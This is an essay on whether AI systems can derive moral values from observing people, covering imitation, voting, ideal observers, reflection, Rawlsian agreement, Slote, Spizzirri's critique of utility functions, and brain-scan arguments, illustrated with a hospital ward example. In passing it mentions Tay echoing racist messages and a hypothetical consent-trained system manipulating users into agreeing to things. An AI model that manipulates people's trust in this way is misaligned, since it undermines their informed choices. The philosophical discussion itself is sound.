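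Kim and colleagues argue that a machine cannot learn what it ought to do just by observing people, because people regularly behave badly. Research finds that most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery and thought it acceptable. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon sent similar messages itself. A robotic wheelchair learned the polite habit of keeping to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded street in New York it might have learned to shove. Designers can choose polite pedestrians for it to copy, but they are then relying on their own idea of politeness, which Kim and colleagues think they should state and defend.

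Their 2018 paper also calls the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. This objection works against copying behaviour, but a defender could propose copying the values people profess instead. A machine could then copy what Batson's supervisors said about favouritism and ignore what they did. But the defender would need a reason to prefer people's words to their actions, and a record of both can't provide one.

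Gabriel's objections concern preferences. Some people want things that harm them, and some want to control others' private lives. People with few opportunities may also learn to want very little, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. The silent patient might be silent because the staff have ignored him for weeks, and a machine that served only the wishes he expresses would ignore him too.

Voting is a more careful version of the same idea. Kim and colleagues set out an argument about self-driving cars: people gave the most points to saving the passenger, the option with the most points is the right one, so saving the passenger is right. The argument is valid, and its second premise is the bridge premise. They object that voters can choose injustice, as Pennsylvania's legislators did in 1838 when they decided, 77 to 45, to deny black men the vote.

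Designers would also have to choose how to count. Suppose five nurses rank three rules for a ward:

| Nurses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loudest patient first | Worst pain first | Longest wait first |
| 2 | Worst pain first | Longest wait first | Loudest patient first |

If the rule with the most first choices wins, the ward will treat the loudest patient first. The Borda count, the method used in the argument about the passenger, here gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. Treating the loudest patient first then gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, and treating the worst pain first gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the ward will treat the worst pain first. The five nurses haven't said which method is fairer, and if they voted on it, somebody would have to decide how to count those votes.

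### Bridge premise: follow an informed and impartial sympathiser

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith starts from people's feelings for one another and corrects them. Smith writes that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, yet he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. But he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith attributes this to the man's ability to see himself as an impartial spectator would. The spectator understands everyone's situation and has no stake in the outcome, so he sees the man as one person among millions.

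In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth used a similar figure to define a right act as one that an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no personal interest or special attachment, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being.

This premise explains why ignorance and self-interest seem to spoil a moral judgement. It also lets designers use what psychologists know about empathy, because a designer could keep the understanding and concern while correcting for favouritism. An ideal observer would imagine the children ahead of Sheri Summers on the waiting list as vividly as he imagined Sheri.

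However, two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree. A stern one and a lenient one could know everything about a thief and his victim and still want different punishments, because an observer of either temperament can be "otherwise normal". Impartiality may also seem the wrong standard for a mother at her daughter's bedside. Defenders can reasonably answer that an impartial observer could approve of every mother looking after her own child. But designers can't record an ideal observer's reactions. They have to predict them by correcting ordinary people's reactions, which requires first deciding which ones need correcting.

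### Bridge premise: do what people would endorse on reflection

Designers could let people correct themselves by adopting the premise that a machine should do what people would want if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. The nurse would probably endorse treating the silent patient once she knew how much pain he was in, without anyone imposing that value on her.

Gabriel considers a version of this approach and finds it less empirical than it looks, since designers have to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they observe. He also recalls Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any aim. For example, a well-informed sadist might reflect for years and still be happy with his life. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, think that reason can also criticise aims, so that it would be irrational to give up one's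 health and friends to count blades of grass. But these philosophers disagree about which aims reason supports, so a designer would have to choose between their views.

The result may also depend on how people reflect. A nurse who reads first about untreated pain and then about exhausted staff might settle on a different rule than if she had read the same articles in the opposite order. Researchers could test this, and if people from many starting points reached the same rule, the order would matter less. Designers could learn from these tests what reflection leads to, but they would still have to defend the premise that a machine ought to follow it, and the sadist is a reason to add some limits.

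### Bridge premise: follow principles people could agree to

Gabriel thinks that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices and beliefs, because people could be mistaken. But he doesn't want designers to look for the true moral theory either. Even if they found it, they couldn't convince everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building it into powerful machines would impose it on everybody who disagreed. He thinks designers should look for fair principles that free and equal people could accept, perhaps for different reasons.

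Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to start from human rights, which already have wide support, from some people because they think life is sacred and from others because rights promote welfare. Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects them to insist on safety and, more tentatively, to want human control and a rule that AI must benefit the worst off. People could also combine their views by voting or discussion, although mathematical results beginning with Kenneth Arrow's show that every consistent way of combining individual rankings breaks some condition that looks reasonable.

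The main practical problem is that people agree most readily on principles that settle few questions. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but disagreed substantially about what these words mean. Africa and South and Central America were also under-represented. Rights against violence have broad support but don't help a hospital ward decide whom to treat first. Rights to health care would offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

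Someone who loses out under a rule could also ask why she should accept an agreement she never made. Rawls would answer that the veil of ignorance stops anyone from tilting the rules in their own favour, so the imagined agreement shows that the rules are fair. This assumes that people are free and equal and that fairness between them matters. Many people who disagree about nearly everything else accept these assumptions, which makes them easier to defend than a complete moral theory. But anyone who thinks that outsiders count for less rejects them, and no survey would prove that person wrong.

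### Slote's attempt to close the gap

In *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), the philosopher Michael Slote argues that our reactions to kindness and cruelty fix what moral words refer to, much as the experience of seeing red fixes what "red" refers to. When an observer sees someone act kindly, she picks up his warmth towards the person he is helping and feels warmly towards the helper in turn. When she sees someone act cruelly, she feels a chill. On Slote's account, moral goodness is whatever causes the warmth, which turns out to be empathic concern for other people.

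If he is right, a psychologist who showed that an act expressed a lack of concern would also have shown that it was wrong. Russell's theorem would still hold, because it is about logic alone. "There is H₂O in the glass" doesn't logically entail "There is water in the glass" either, but anyone who has learned what water is can infer one from the other. Designers would then have discovered their bridge premise rather than chosen it. The theory also explains why people who have never studied ethics are so sure that cruelty is wrong.

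G. E. Moore objected that any such definition leaves a question open. Someone can agree that an act would warm every empathic observer and still wonder whether it was right. The same question arises for Firth, who meant his ideal observer as an account of what "right" means. Moore's test isn't decisive, because people once wondered whether water was H₂O, and it was. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a harder case, a planet whose inhabitants use "good" as we do, to praise people and decide what to do, but feel warmth toward obedience. On Slote's account, their word refers to obedience and ours to concern, so if they called a kind rebel bad and we called her good, neither side would be mistaken. Yet we would seem to be disagreeing.

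A mild version of this problem already exists on Earth, since people empathise more with their own group. Slote appeals to fully developed empathy, which could rule out some of this favouritism. But psychologists can measure only how empathy develops, so someone still has to judge what counts as fully developed.

### Whether assuming a utility function only moves the gap

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may seem to avoid the problem of getting an "ought" from observation, because its designers assume from the start that the person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and that the machine should help to raise that number. Observation is then needed only to fill in the numbers.

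Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that this "relocates" the gap without crossing it. He says the assumption that human values form a utility function is a disguised normative commitment, and he thinks it is false. Following Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single number can rank every outcome. He adds that machines change the world in ways that make old definitions fit badly. For example, a system trained to get its users' consent might become so trusted that they agree to things they would otherwise refuse. The "trap" is the combination of these problems, and designers fall into it when they fix a machine's values and stop revising them.

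Spizzirri is right that the gap between "is" and "ought" has moved, but that may be an improvement. Every method needs a premise to bridge it, and critics can argue with one that designers have written down. He also conflates the descriptive claim that people have utility functions, which may well be false, with the normative claim that machines ought to serve those functions. A designer could treat the function as a rough approximation, as economists often do, and argue separately that machines ought to serve it.

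The point about liberty and equality is harder to answer. A designer could leave some outcomes unranked, but Spizzirri objects that the machine has to act eventually. It would then need hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a person to decide each case. The last two seem tolerable. If two options really have no common measure, picking either may not be a mistake, and the machine could refer only the most important choices to a person.

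He also considers moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He allows that it may be correct, but says designers would still need to know when they had found those truths. Telling the machine to work out values by a rational procedure wouldn't solve this, because philosophers disagree about the procedure. He suggests a machine whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. But Tay's behaviour also developed in this way. Revising a machine's values helps only if the revisions are improvements, and people need a normative standard to tell whether they are.

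### Can brain scans discredit a moral intuition?

Joshua Greene argues that neuroscience can help people decide which intuitions to trust. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people who were considering dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Dilemmas that involve hurting someone at close quarters, like this one, produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than dilemmas such as whether to divert the trolley with a switch. Most people would use the switch but wouldn't push. Greene suggests that they refuse to push because of an automatic reaction that evolved in response to hands-on violence. He thinks it shouldn't matter morally whether a killer uses his hands or a switch, so we should trust this reaction less and give more weight to the number of lives.

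Selim Berker replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the scans contribute nothing to this conclusion. It depends on the moral claim that closeness doesn't matter, which Greene reached without the scans. Anyone who accepts that claim can discount judgements that depend on closeness, whichever part of the brain produces them. A person who thinks closeness does matter could accept all the scan results and still refuse to push.

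In 2014 Greene granted that such arguments need a moral premise, but he pointed out that it can be one hardly anybody disputes. Suppose a hospital discovered that its nurses gave more painkillers to patients who looked like their own relatives. Nearly everyone already thinks that such a resemblance shouldn't matter, and the nurses wouldn't have known that it did. The discovery would give them a reason to change. Greene is right about cases like this, though the hospital could make the discovery from its prescription records. In the footbridge case the moral premise is itself in dispute, so Berker's objection stands.

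### One habit on a ward

Suppose researchers watch a hospital ward and find that the nurses go first to the patients they can see from their desk. The hospital is designing a program to send nurses to patients. Only one nurse is free when a man in view of the desk rates his pain at 4 out of 10 and a woman round the corner rates hers at 6.

| Bridge premise | Where the program should send her |
|---|---|
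| Machines should have the values people show | To the man, because nurses go first to patients in view |
| Follow an informed and impartial sympathiser | To the woman, because her pain is worse and being out of view doesn't make it matter less |
| Do what people would endorse on reflection | To the woman if the nurses call their habit an oversight, or to the man if they would defend it |
| Follow principles people could agree to | To the woman, unless patients who didn't know which bed they would get would also limit how long anyone waits, and the man has reached the limit |
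| Empathy fixes what is right | To the man, unless her need is much greater |

The last row follows from Slote's view that people have stronger duties to those whose suffering they perceive, because empathy responds more strongly to it. He would say that walking past a drowning child is worse than not giving to save a distant one. A pain rating of 9 might be enough for the nurse to go round the corner.

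The nurses' habit and the pain ratings are the same in every row. For the row about reflection, the hospital would have to collect more data by asking the nurses about their habit. They might say they had never noticed it, or they might say they keep patients at risk of collapse near the desk. In the second case, the man's rating of 4 leaves out something important, and an impartial sympathiser who knew this might also send the nurse to him.

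If the hospital moved the desk so that the woman was in view and the man wasn't, a program that copied the nurses would start sending help to her first. On Slote's account, the stronger duty would also shift to her. He could defend this by saying it is worse to turn away from someone whose pain one can see. But that wouldn't apply to the program, which has both ratings on the same screen wherever the desk is.
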